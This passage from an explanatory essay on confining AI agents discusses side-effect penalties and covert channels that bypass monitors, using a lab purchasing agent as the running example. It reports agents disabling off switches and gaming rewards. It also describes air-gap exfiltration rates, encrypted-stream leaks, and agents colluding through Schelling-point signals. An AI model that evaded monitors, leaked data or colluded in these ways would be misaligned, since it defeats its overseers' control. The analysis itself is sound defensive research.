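| Moves the samples | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Moves them and stops the colleague | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Moves them, then puts them back | 8 | 0 | 10 |

If the baseline is the morning, the agent does best by preventing its colleague from working. If the baseline is an idle agent, it does best by collecting its reward and then letting the samples spoil, as they would have without it. Krakovna and colleagues observed both behaviours in small simulated worlds. In one, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. In another, it rescued a vase from a belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to break.

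The last column compares each action with doing nothing at that step alone, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its work. Krakovna and colleagues found that this baseline avoided both problems when they combined it with a suitable measure of distance. Their measure is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states, so breaking a hundred vases counts as worse than breaking one.

But the one-step baseline needs a forecast to catch delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the broken vase too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare simulated futures after the action and after doing nothing. Their agents had a perfect simulator for this. The laboratory has no such simulator for its supplier, so calculating the penalty again requires foreseeing consequences, which is difficult.

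Doing nothing isn't always safe, either. A car on a motorway will probably crash if its driver does nothing (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*). If doing nothing would spoil the samples, saving them incurs a penalty, and with a large enough β the agent lets them spoil.

The result depends just as much on what d measures, so whoever chooses d is again listing what matters. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the total mass of its waste. If one reaction releases 5 kg of a poison and another releases 50 kg of oxygen, the reaction that releases poison gets the smaller penalty. No value of β corrects this, because mass is the wrong variable. In the freezer example, d counts samples, so an order that leaves the clinic without supplies adds nothing to the penalty.

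An agent can disable its own off switch even when the baseline for judging its effects seems cautious. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' worlds, an agent whose effects were compared with doing nothing disabled the switch under several penalties that counted only losses of ability. Penalties that also counted gains prevented this, but they also discourage the agent from making improvements.

More recent tools apply a cruder test while the agent is running. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions POLAR, which blocks calls whose actions are hard to reverse. This test needs no baseline, but somebody still has to know which actions are hard to reverse.

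### Removing the reason to use a path

Sometimes the laboratory can't say what the right outcome is. For example, it doesn't want the agent to manipulate the operator's opinion of the agent, but no particular opinion is the correct one to reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training the agent so that it gains nothing from changing things like this opinion. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose.

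Their method gives the agent credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. In the modified training, the calculation assumes that the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, so pushing never appears to open the short way and the agent goes the long way.

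If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent does take the short way. It responds to changes in the delicate state without having a reason to cause them. An impact penalty, by contrast, would give the agent a reason to keep the person where they are. Krueger and colleagues make a similar point about readers, who should remain free to change their views when they meet good arguments.

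For the laboratory, this would mean scoring each report as if the operator had the opinion they would have formed after reading a standard report. The agent would then gain nothing by persuading the operator. Its reports could still affect the operator's opinion, though, and an accurate one might persuade the operator as a side effect.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues show what happens when it isn't stable by rerunning Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. The method slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. But interests still drifted, as they did even when the recommendations were random, because users in this simulation always become more interested in whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge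 that examples can disprove stability but that proving it seems hard.

The designers also have to estimate how the operator's opinion would have developed without the agent's influence. Experiments alone can't generally establish this beyond a single step, so the designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

### Proofs about a model of the world

A more ambitious proposal is to prove in advance that an agent's actions will have acceptable consequences. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such approaches, each with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the agent affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* provides a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that anyone can check.

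They argue that tests alone can't give strong guarantees. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but that may change if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. This is again the problem of performative prediction. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

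Their definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. This moves the requirement of complete mediation into the model. If the model omits a harmful effect, the agent can still cause that harm even when the proof is correct.

The model doesn't have to be exact, however. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that, where feasible, it should allow for more possibilities than will actually occur. Suppose the supplier has between 20 and 60 boxes of a reagent, and the clinic needs 10 of them before the next delivery. The verifier can prove that an order of up to 10 boxes is safe without knowing the exact stock. It has to refuse an order for 30, even though that might be safe. If the supplier confirms that it has 45 boxes, the limit rises to 35. Rough knowledge is therefore enough for a guarantee, but it leads to needless refusals. If the model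 leaves out the clinic, though, the verifier will approve an order for all 45 boxes, and the clinic will get none.

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, objects that this approach only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. That effort might be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, an Alignment Forum post, questions whether such proofs have ever worked for physical systems at the scale the approach's supporters want.

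A commenter on that post replied that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones for easy verification. The commenter added that physicists already have a complete formal account of the laws that govern everyday matter. The first point is good, and it also answers the objection from undecidability. The second doesn't help the laboratory much, because nobody can work out from the laws of physics how many boxes are in a warehouse or whether a clinic is about to order some.

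*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists "you can't get a good enough world model" among the main criticisms. It claims only that the approach is worth serious investment and that no criticism so far undermines this. That claim seems fair for closed systems such as a freezer's controller, where engineers can list the relevant variables. For orders placed with outside companies, the proof is only as reliable as someone's knowledge of who else those companies serve. The laboratory could compare the model's predictions with events and stop the agent when they diverge, which limits how long an error in the model can cause harm.

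### What the laboratory can take back

A laboratory that can't foresee every effect can still arrange to undo some of them. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. They rank other actions below exactly restorable ones, starting with those that people can compensate for at a known cost, then those that are hard to recover from, and finally those that are irreversible.

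A held order that never leaves the monitor meets all three conditions. Once the supplier has read an order, it no longer meets the third, so cancelling it is at best compensation. Suppose the supplier packs at 5 p.m. and accepts unopened returns for 14 days:

| When someone notices the mistake | What the laboratory can do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| While the monitor holds the order | Drop it | The delay to its own work |
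| Before 5 p.m. on the day of the order | Cancel it | The supplier may already have turned another customer away |
| Within 14 days of delivery | Return unopened boxes | Shipping costs, and the days when nobody else could buy the boxes |
| After opening the boxes | Use them or give them away | The purchase |
| After the clinic runs out | Send the clinic some boxes | The tests that the clinic has already cancelled |

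Undoing an action can also cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change a different paragraph and then restored the saved original. This removed the agent's edit but also erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A method that compared the versions paragraph by paragraph kept the later work, but it left the decision to a person when the agent and the second writer had edited the same line. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had added to it. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a check for successful restoration would have passed.

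People also disagree about which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi's draft register covers 536 tools, of which 203 change something, and it classes 115 of those as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a selection, with an AI suggesting many of the ratings, his ratings matched the register for only 75 of 148 tools and were stricter for 67. Some of the differences depended on whether to count outsiders who might see the change. One reviewer's ratings can't establish which labels are right, but these suggest that a label can depend on what people count as part of an action's effect.

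Holding orders before release helps only if the evidence of a mistake appears during the hold. Holding every order for a day would give staff time to notice a duplicate, but it would not reveal the clinic's shortage, which might begin three weeks later in another organisation. To avoid causing that shortage, the laboratory would do better to ask the supplier about its stock before releasing a large order, or to buy ten boxes a week instead of forty at once. Smaller orders would let the supplier restock in between and let the laboratory stop after the first ten boxes if it heard of a problem, though it would probably lose the bulk discount.

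## Can timing, power and other physical channels be closed?

The laboratory's monitor receives a bulk order before the supplier does, but it does not detect the bursts of computing that slow down a neighbouring program on the shared server.

Every computation affects its surroundings. It takes time, and other programs may have to wait. A busy processor draws more power than an idle one, and nearly all of that power turns into heat. Fans get louder as they speed up to remove the heat, and changing currents give off radio waves. Each program also leaves traces in the processor's *caches*, small fast memories that hold recently used data, and these traces affect how quickly the next program runs.

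A software monitor acts when a program requests an operation, such as opening a file or sending a message, but arithmetic and memory reads go straight to the hardware. Even Saltzer and Schroeder's descriptor register doesn't help, because a permitted read still changes the cache. A monitor that inspected every instruction would be too slow to use. It would also have no good basis for refusing any of them, because the agent's useful work consists of the same instructions.

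Engineers close timing, power and other physical channels by removing whatever the sender and receiver share, such as a cache, a power line or the air in a room.

### Measurements across an air gap

A computer behind an *air gap* has no cable or wireless link to other networks. Researchers have sent data across such gaps in many ways. *LED-it-GO* (2017) lists the highest data rates reported at the time for several physical effects, and *POWER-SUPPLaY* (2020) adds measurements of sound from power supplies. The last column below shows how long it would take to send a 256-bit encryption key at each rate.

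| Physical effect | Rate | Distance | Receiver | Time for a key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio emission | Up to 4,800 bits per second | About 5–10 m | Radio equipment | 0.05 seconds |
| Blinking disk light | Up to 4,000 bits per second | Line of sight | Camera or light sensor | 0.06 seconds |
| Power supply sound, nearby | Up to 40 bits per second | Up to 1 m | Microphone | 6 seconds |
| Power supply sound, farther away | 5 bits per second | 6 m | Microphone | 51 seconds |
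| Fan noise | 900 bits per hour | At most about 15 m | Microphone | 17 minutes |
| Heat | 1–8 bits per hour | 40 cm | Temperature sensors in the next computer | 32 hours to 11 days |

Several of these parts have nothing to do with communication. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) also describes radio signals from a computer's memory. *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) mentions channels that vary a computer's voltage or current, and magnetic channels, which are usually slow. Most air-gap channels work in only one direction, but *BitWhisper* (2015) demonstrated heat signals that can travel both ways between adjacent computers.

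The rates are best cases, because researchers designed both the sender and the receiver. The power supply result at 6 metres, with errors in up to 1.2% of bits, came from a computer with an unusually loud power supply. On other machines in the same experiments, the signal reached only 2 or 3 metres.

Each of these channels also needs a receiver within range, running software that can interpret the signal. In the laboratory, that could be a phone on a desk or another computer whose software cooperates with the agent. An agent that can write emails has easier ways to reach an accomplice. Physical channels matter more when those easier routes are closed, as in Cohen and colleagues' sealed room.

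### Encrypted replies that reveal their topic

An observer can read some physical channels without any equipment in the room. Language models usually *stream* their replies, sending each word or part of a word as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the words, but common methods add only a constant number of bytes to each piece, so anyone who can watch the connection can work out the size of each piece as well as see when it was sent.

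*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested how much this reveals. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and put each to 28 language models 100 times. They also asked up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained programs to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the sizes and timing of the encrypted pieces, and tested the programs on wordings left out of the training.

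The best program scored above 97% for 17 of the models on a standard measure that penalises both missed targets and false alarms. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models. McDonald and Bar Or also estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, an eavesdropper could find 5–20% of those conversations without any false alarms for 17 models. They extrapolated this from a test with roughly equal numbers of target and other conversations, so the real false-alarm rate could be higher. But the programs improved with more training data, which a government or an internet provider could collect.

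OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other companies declined or did not reply. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece of the reply. McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on versions of GPT-4o mini: adding random text, sending several pieces together, and mixing in fake pieces. Each reduced the attack's score from about 98% to between 93% and 95%. GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect, though. For most other models they tested, sending five pieces at a time removed most of the risk. They judged that random text probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques. Sending pieces of equal size at a constant rate would protect much better, but it uses more bandwidth and delays the reply.

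Security researchers call an unintended leak like the one from these models a *side channel*. An agent could also use the same path deliberately. By choosing between a short and a long word at 20 points in a reply, it could send up to 20 bits to anyone watching the connection. A monitor that approved every word would not stop this. The path also lies on the connection to the model's provider, which Hempel and colleagues treat as internal to the agent.

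### Circuits that exploited their surroundings

People chose which physical effects to use in the air-gap experiments, but two experiments with *evolutionary algorithms* show that automatic optimisation can find such effects by itself. These algorithms repeatedly test many designs, keep the best and make variations of them.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to connect the parts of a reconfigurable chip into a circuit that could tell two tones apart. *Evolution in Materio* gives the tones as 1 kHz and 10 kHz. The resulting circuit worked only at the temperature of Thompson's laboratory and relied on that chip's manufacturing quirks.

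Bird and Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary algorithm to try to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular, repeating signal. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the algorithm produced a radio receiver instead. The tracks on the circuit board acted as an antenna, and the circuit amplified signals from nearby computers. Each test lasted only two milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score. Bird and Layzell concluded that unconstrained evolution of this kind "will potentially exploit any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behavior".

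Both algorithms scored designs on real hardware, so anything that affected the output could affect the score, including things the designers had not thought of. An engineer filling in Kemmerer's matrix for the oscillator would probably not have included a row for radio noise from the office computers.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about present AI agents, which do not design their own circuits by such a search. Training a language model adjusts numbers in software, and the model's score doesn't normally depend on the temperature of the chip. Both circuits also took something in from their surroundings but did not send a message, which would have required a receiver able to decode it. This kind of search also often fails. *Evolution in Materio* reports that some attempts to evolve a tone discriminator in a physical material did not work.

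The comparison would be closer if developers scored an agent during training on how fast its code runs on a shared machine, because the score would then depend on caches and other programs. OpenAI's review found that training had reinforced improvised communication between agents, but those messages travelled through software, so we can't infer from the finding whether a language model would learn to use heat or radio.

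### Partition, flush and pad

The best-developed method for closing timing channels inside a computer is *time protection*, which researchers built into seL4, a small operating system kernel. Machine-checked proofs show that seL4 has no storage channels through any machine state the kernel handles, but these proofs don't cover timing.

Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, combine three measures. Suppose the purchasing agent and a neighbouring program take turns on one processor core, the part of a processor that runs a program:

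- **Partition.** The kernel gives each program its own section of the large caches and its own copy of the kernel, so that neither can push out the other's data.
- **Flush.** The kernel can't divide the small caches inside the core, so it empties them at every switch.
- **Pad.** Emptying a cache takes longer if the agent has changed more of the data in it, so the neighbour could learn something from the length of the switch. The kernel therefore always waits as long as the slowest case would take.

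The kernel also prevents the agent from setting a timer that would interrupt the neighbour's turn.

Ge and colleagues measured the effect by writing pairs of programs that tried to signal to each other through various parts of the hardware. The table gives the estimated number of bits that got through per use. The last column shows how large that estimate could be by chance if there were no leak.

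| Processor and channel | Unprotected | With time protection | Explainable by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, first-level data cache | 4.0 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| Intel, second-level cache | 2.7 | 0.0505 | 0.0037 |
| Arm, first-level data cache | 2.0 | 0.0302 | 0.0397 |
| Arm, time taken to empty caches | 1.4 | 0.0163 | 0.0246 |

Time protection left no measurable leak in three of these channels, but the Intel second-level cache still leaked. Ge and colleagues suspect the *prefetcher*, which loads data before a program requests it and which the kernel couldn't reset. When they switched off the data prefetcher, the leak fell to 0.0064 bits, still slightly more than chance would explain.

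The direct slowdown is small. Emptying the small caches took at most 45 microseconds, under half a per cent of a 10-millisecond turn. Ge and colleagues also ran four test programs alongside an attacking program. With full protection, the test programs ran between 5.5% slower and 5.8% faster. Some ran faster because the attacker could no longer push their data out of the cache.

These figures leave out idle processor cores, which may be the largest loss of computing capacity. Programs on different cores can signal to each other through their shared connection to memory, and time protection doesn't close that channel. To confine a program that might leak on purpose, Ge and colleagues assume that the whole processor runs only one security domain at a time. A security domain is a group of programs that are allowed to share information. If the agent needed two cores of a 32-core server, the other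 30 would be idle during its turn unless the laboratory had other work in the same domain.

Better hardware makes flushing more reliable. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (Wistoff and Schneider, 2022) describes a processor instruction that clears the leftover state in a core and makes the time of the switch independent of what ran before. The instruction reduced performance by about 2% on a simple open-source processor. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) adapted the idea to a faster and more complicated design, where it reduced performance by 1.0%.

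Installing seL4 on an ordinary server won't give the laboratory complete protection, though. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that develops the method, says on its page *Time Protection* that complete time protection isn't possible on present hardware. The tests also used general-purpose processors rather than the specialised chips that usually run large language models.

### What researchers have proved about timing

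Measurements can reveal a leak but can't prove that none exists. Buckley, Sison and colleagues worked on such a proof in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023). Predicting the exact timing of a modern processor is hopeless, partly because manufacturers don't publish the details, so the researchers reduced the problem to one about memory addresses. Their model of the kernel keeps a list of every address that might be used during a program's turn. If all of these addresses lie in that program's own partition, and the hardware can flush everything that the kernel can't partition, then nothing the program does can affect another program's timing.

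The proof assumes a kernel model that keeps such a list and is already secure in other respects, and hardware that behaves as specified. It covers only a single core and programs that are not allowed to communicate at all. Buckley and colleagues also exclude temperature, power draw, radio emission and sound, so even a complete proof of time protection would cover none of the channels in the air-gap table.

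In the earlier design, Ge and colleagues tried to hide the use of some shared kernel data by loading all of it into the cache at every switch. Buckley and colleagues found that this doesn't reliably leave the cache in a known state, because the result depends on rules for replacing old data that manufacturers don't disclose.

The proof of time protection for seL4 itself is unfinished. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) reported in September that work on the kernel's abstract model was still in progress. The proof for the program code depends on that model.

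Timing can also leak information between programs that are allowed to communicate in only one direction. Suppose a neighbouring program may send data to the agent through shared memory, but the agent may send nothing back. When the agent reads the data, it can push some of the neighbour's data out of the cache. The neighbour's next access is then slower, which reveals that the agent has read something. The kernel can prevent this by copying data between separate areas of memory, but Sison puts the overhead at about 19–34% per page of memory. His group is now testing a cache with adjustable partitions that the kernel can flush separately.

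### Separate machines

The laboratory could avoid most of this work by giving the agent its own server. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, recommended this for military computers, on which programs that handled secrets shared processors with programs that were not allowed to see them. They compared four ways of dividing a shared resource such as processor time:

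| Method | How it works | Does it create a covert channel? |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Each side has fixed turns, even when it has nothing to do | No |
| Dynamic | Time goes to whichever side needs it now | Yes |
| Delayed | The secret side may borrow idle time, but the other side gets its share back without noticing the loan | No |
| Manual | People adjust the shares, using information from outside the system | No |

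Dynamic sharing makes the best use of a machine, but it opens the load channel on Lampson's list. Static sharing avoids that channel but leaves idle time unused. Delayed and manual sharing are compromises between the two, and they suit some resources better than others.

Proctor and Neumann doubted that a practical general-purpose kernel could divide all its resources, including memory and its own working time, into fixed shares. They also thought that a processor limited to fixed shares would hardly be more efficient than several separate processors, which were getting cheaper. They therefore proposed a separate processor for each level of secrecy, connected only through simple shared devices such as specially designed disk drives, though they acknowledged that nobody had yet built such a drive. They rejected adding noise or delays to a channel because they thought this only postpones the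 leak.

The laboratory would need only one more server and a little electricity to adopt the proposal, which closes every channel through a shared cache or processor. It is simpler than time protection and doesn't depend on an unfinished proof. But the language model behind the agent usually runs on the provider's machines. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier research in which one customer of such a service could infer another's prompts, because replies came faster when the service had already processed similar text. The laboratory can't separate those machines itself, so it would have to pay for dedicated hardware or run its own model.

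### Shielding and power filtering

Two servers in the same room still share its air, and often a power line. A metal enclosure weakens radio signals, sound insulation muffles the fans, and tape covers a blinking light. Distance also helps, especially against heat, which carried a signal only 40 centimetres in the air-gap measurements.

Most of these measures weaken a signal without eliminating it. Under a standard model of noise, the capacity of a channel is

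C = B log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second,

where B is the range of frequencies it uses, in hertz, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Suppose a radio signal from the server covers 1,000 hertz and is 1,000 times as strong as the noise at the receiver. Its capacity is then about 10,000 bits per second. A shield that reduces the signal's power by a factor of a million brings this down to 1.4 bits per second. A second shield of the same quality leaves about one bit every eight days. An accomplice could undo some of this by moving the receiver closer.

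The enclosure also needs openings to let electricity in and heat out, and both vary with the server's work. A filter on the power line smooths out fast changes in current, but it can't hide that the server was busy all morning and idle in the afternoon. To hide this, the laboratory would have to keep the server's power draw constant by running useless computation whenever the agent is idle. This applies padding to power instead of time, and it would keep the heat output nearly constant too. If the server draws 400 watts at full load and 160 watts on average, constant power would use two and a half times as much electricity.

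Few laboratories would do this for an agent that buys pipette tips. It makes more sense for a machine that holds valuable secrets and has no network connection, because an emission could be the easiest remaining way to get the secrets out.

### What still has to leave the machine

Suppose the laboratory does all of this and puts the agent on its own server in a shielded room, with a constant power draw. The laboratory still wants the weekly report and the orders, so the agent must still send information out. Ge and colleagues concluded that covert channels are impossible to prevent when programs in a public cloud can communicate with the outside world. They aimed only to stop such programs from spying on each other.

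Proctor and Neumann reached a similar conclusion about releasing information from a secret system to people with lower clearance. A malicious program can hide other data in what it releases, so the release is itself a channel. They wanted a person to carry out some critical step of each release by hand. In the laboratory, that person would be the operator, whom the agent may be able to persuade.

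The laboratory can still remove the physical variation from its output. If the agent may send the report at any minute of an eight-hour day, its choice among 480 minutes can carry almost nine bits. The monitor can hold the report until 5 p.m. on Friday and pad it to a fixed length. If no report is ready, the monitor can send an empty form, but the form still reveals that the agent missed the deadline, which conveys one bit. The report's words also still get through, along with anything the agent has hidden in them.

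Orders could also go out in a single batch at 5 p.m. A supplier would then learn nothing from the time of day the agent placed each one, but an urgent order, such as a replacement for a broken freezer, would have to wait with routine orders like pipette tips.

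## Does limiting a channel's capacity limit the harm?

After the laboratory fixes the report's time and length, the agent can still send hidden information through its choice of words and facts. Lampson suggested in 1973 that if closing a channel is impractical, its capacity could still be reduced. Whether that protects the laboratory depends on how much harm the agent can do by sending a few bits.

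### How engineers calculate capacity

The formula log₂ n works when every signal takes the same time and always arrives intact. If signals take different times, engineers count messages. Let N(t) be the number of different messages that a sender can complete in exactly time t. The guide by the National Computer Security Center gives the capacity as

C = lim log₂ N(t) / t, as t grows without limit.

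Suppose a channel has two signals, one that takes one second and one that takes two. Every message begins with one or the other, so the number of possible messages lasting t seconds is N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2). N(t) grows by a factor of about 1.618 per second, so the capacity is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per second.

The guide applies the method to an IBM PS/2 computer. The channel through an empty or occupied directory could carry 0.512 bits per second, and a channel that filled a shared table of files could carry 47.63. These are upper limits, because the calculation assumes no noise and no other programs running. Other programs can reduce the capacity by up to about 75%, but a sender can combine the capacities of several channels by using them in parallel.

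For noisy channels, Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, use Shannon's general definition. If X is the signal sent and Y the signal received, the capacity per use is the largest possible value of

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the receiver's uncertainty about the signal beforehand and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The sender maximises this by choosing how often to use each signal. Designers can reduce the capacity per second by adding noise or by making signals take longer.

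Both remedies can also get in the way of honest users. In one of Moskowitz and Kang's examples, a database accepts an update only if every program holding a copy agrees, so a program can signal by refusing. The system could hide such signals by making programs refuse at random, but then honest updates fail too. With 13 other programs besides the sender and receiver, their model gives these results:

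| Chance that each program refuses at random | Capacity per attempt | Average attempts per honest update |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10% | 0.15 bits | 4.9 |
| 20% | 0.03 bits | 28 |
| 30% | 0.005 bits | 211 |

Some methods reduce performance much less. The National Computer Security Center's guide describes "fuzzy time", which makes the clocks that programs can read less precise. It slowed one computer by only 5–6%.

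### The Orange Book's thresholds

The US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria, nicknamed the Orange Book, include a short section called *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. It gives three thresholds:

| Capacity | Recommendation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | Too high for a system that anyone calls secure | Many computer terminals ran at about this speed |
| Below 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings | Such channels are often deep in the design, and narrowing them could be very expensive |
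| Above 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to record the channel's use, wherever possible | Recording need not slow the system, and it lets administrators detect and correct a serious leak |

These thresholds reflect the equipment of the time and the cost of repairs, not an estimate of the harm a leak would cause. The National Computer Security Center later acknowledged that no specific policy justified the two lower figures, and gave two examples to show that the right limit depends on the secret being protected.

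In the first example, a system holds 10,000 satellite images of crops, each about 2.1 million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the Orange Book's "high" rate, would leak about 18 images an hour, or less than 0.2% of the collection. The guide calls this threat negligible because administrators would probably notice such a long leak. In the second example, a system creates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of only 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes. The guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which a key would expire before it had fully leaked.

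Capacity can also mislead because it is a long-run average. Moskowitz and Kang describe a channel in which the first bit takes one clock tick to send, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. Its capacity is zero, yet it delivers 4 bits in 15 ticks without error. They propose a *small message criterion*, which states how many bits may leak, in how much time and with what accuracy. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* likewise distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from those that only a sustained leak would compromise.

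### Oracles with short answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, apply the idea of narrowing to an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. They assume that the oracle is extremely intelligent and wants to escape, and that at least one possible answer would eventually lead someone to release it. Their *low-bandwidth oracle* may choose only from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". For more general questions, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only answers shorter than that.

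Answers that are safe individually may not be safe in combination. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and a second oracle for the rest. Each half comes from a list of 32 safe messages, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations, and the oracles might collude. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider splitting the answer safe only if people can verify and reward the first half before asking for the second. Each oracle must also maximize only the reward for its current answer, as in Cohen and colleagues' sealed room. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over many harmless answers.

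A short answer can also cause the outcome it predicts, like the forecasts of scarce reagents in the weekly report. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider questions that allow this the worst to ask, because the oracle can choose the outcome by predicting it.

Their other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, doesn't limit the length of answers. Occasionally, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If people can read the answer, the oracle gets no reward, so it gains nothing by influencing them, provided it can't manipulate the automatic scoring. But the method works only for questions whose answers a machine can score, such as what the price of a reagent will be next month.

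### Fixed windows, sizes and templates

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for AI agents that would narrow the channels left after other controls. Even with those other controls, an agent could signal through when it makes a request, whether it makes one at all, how large its outputs are, and which acceptable phrasing or summary it chooses. The proposed measures include releasing requests in fixed time windows, padding outputs to fixed sizes, requiring templates and limiting the rate of requests.

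Suppose the purchasing agent may send a supplier one message a day:

| What the agent can vary | Options before | Measure | Options after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minute of sending | 480 | Four release times a day | 4 |
| The length | 1,000 | Padding to one size | 1 |
| The content | Too many to count | Templates with fixed choices | 16 |

Before these measures, time and length alone give 480,000 combinations. Including the option of sending nothing, that is 18.9 bits a day, not counting the content. With the measures in place, there are 4 × 16 + 1 = 65 options, or about 6 bits.

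Zhao and colleagues say that covert channels can't be eliminated. They aim for slow channels that people can model and monitor. They haven't built their proposed design, so they have no measurements of how much information would still get through.

### A year of weekly reports

Suppose the laboratory has narrowed the weekly report until only 16 versions are possible, all equally acceptable. Each report can carry log₂ 16 = 4 bits, which makes 208 bits over 52 weeks, about enough for 26 characters of text. The rate is some 15,000 times lower than the lowest Orange Book threshold. The laboratory could go further and allow only two versions, or one bit a week:

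| What the agent passes on | Bits | Time with 16 versions | Time with two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file of one megabyte | 8,000,000 | 38,000 years | 153,000 years |
| An encryption key | 256 | 64 weeks | 4.9 years |
| The name of one of 1,000 people | 10 | 3 weeks | 10 weeks |
| The answer to an agreed yes-or-no question | 1 | The first report | The first report |

The file was already safe with 16 versions. Reducing the capacity by three-quarters helps protect the key, which the laboratory could replace every year, but the yes-or-no answer still gets out in the first report. To stop that, the laboratory would have to allow only one version.

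### The strategic confinement argument

The word "agreed" in the last row matters because whoever reads the bit must know which question it answers. Schroeder de Witt argues that capable agents may not need to agree on the question in advance.

He starts from Lampson's example of a program that hides a customer's data in its bill. If the customer can check only that the bill looks plausible, the leak is still at most the capacity of one bill times the number of bills. With an ordinary program, this limit is reassuring, because the program has no reason to favour the most damaging part of the data. A *strategic* program can reason about what to send:

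1. The sender and receiver share a lot of knowledge about the world, so both can work out which fact would be most damaging, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan.
2. Each expects the other to think of that fact. Game theorists call such an obvious choice a *Schelling point*: people settle on it without discussion because it stands out.
3. The sender therefore spends no capacity on identifying the question, only on the answer, which may take one bit.

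A limit on the information that escapes therefore need not limit the harm. According to Schroeder de Witt, a security argument can infer one from the other only if it also establishes at least one of three conditions:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver don't share enough expectations for a harmful fact to stand out to both.
- The remaining capacity is below the *entropy* of the most harmful fact, meaning the average number of bits needed to convey it.

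Ordinary narrowing often meets the third condition when the harm depends on leaking many bits, as with a large file. But a yes-or-no fact has at most one bit of entropy, and only 0.08 bits if the answer is "yes" 1% of the time. The channel's total capacity must stay below that entropy for as long as the fact matters. A channel that carries 0.1 bits a week can carry a full bit in ten weeks. Even a single leak of 0.1 bits can let the receiver correctly guess a fact that is equally likely to be true or false about 68% of the time, instead of 50%.

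Schroeder de Witt accepts that this is compression, with shared knowledge as the codebook, but says that dismissing it as only compression misses the point. Capacity calculations already allow for any code, but they don't account for the sender's ability to choose what to send according to the damage it will do.

### Testing the argument on a price negotiation

Suppose the laboratory is about to negotiate next year's reagent prices. The purchasing agent knows whether a rival supplier has made an offer. The current supplier uses its own AI agent to read incoming orders, and the purchasing agent could tell it whether there is a rival offer by ordering either 40 or 41 boxes.

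The signal does harm only if the receiver can act on it, as the supplier can because it sets the price. The channel must also have enough capacity to carry the fact. Revealing whether a rival offer exists takes one bit, while describing a confidential chemical process might take many thousands.

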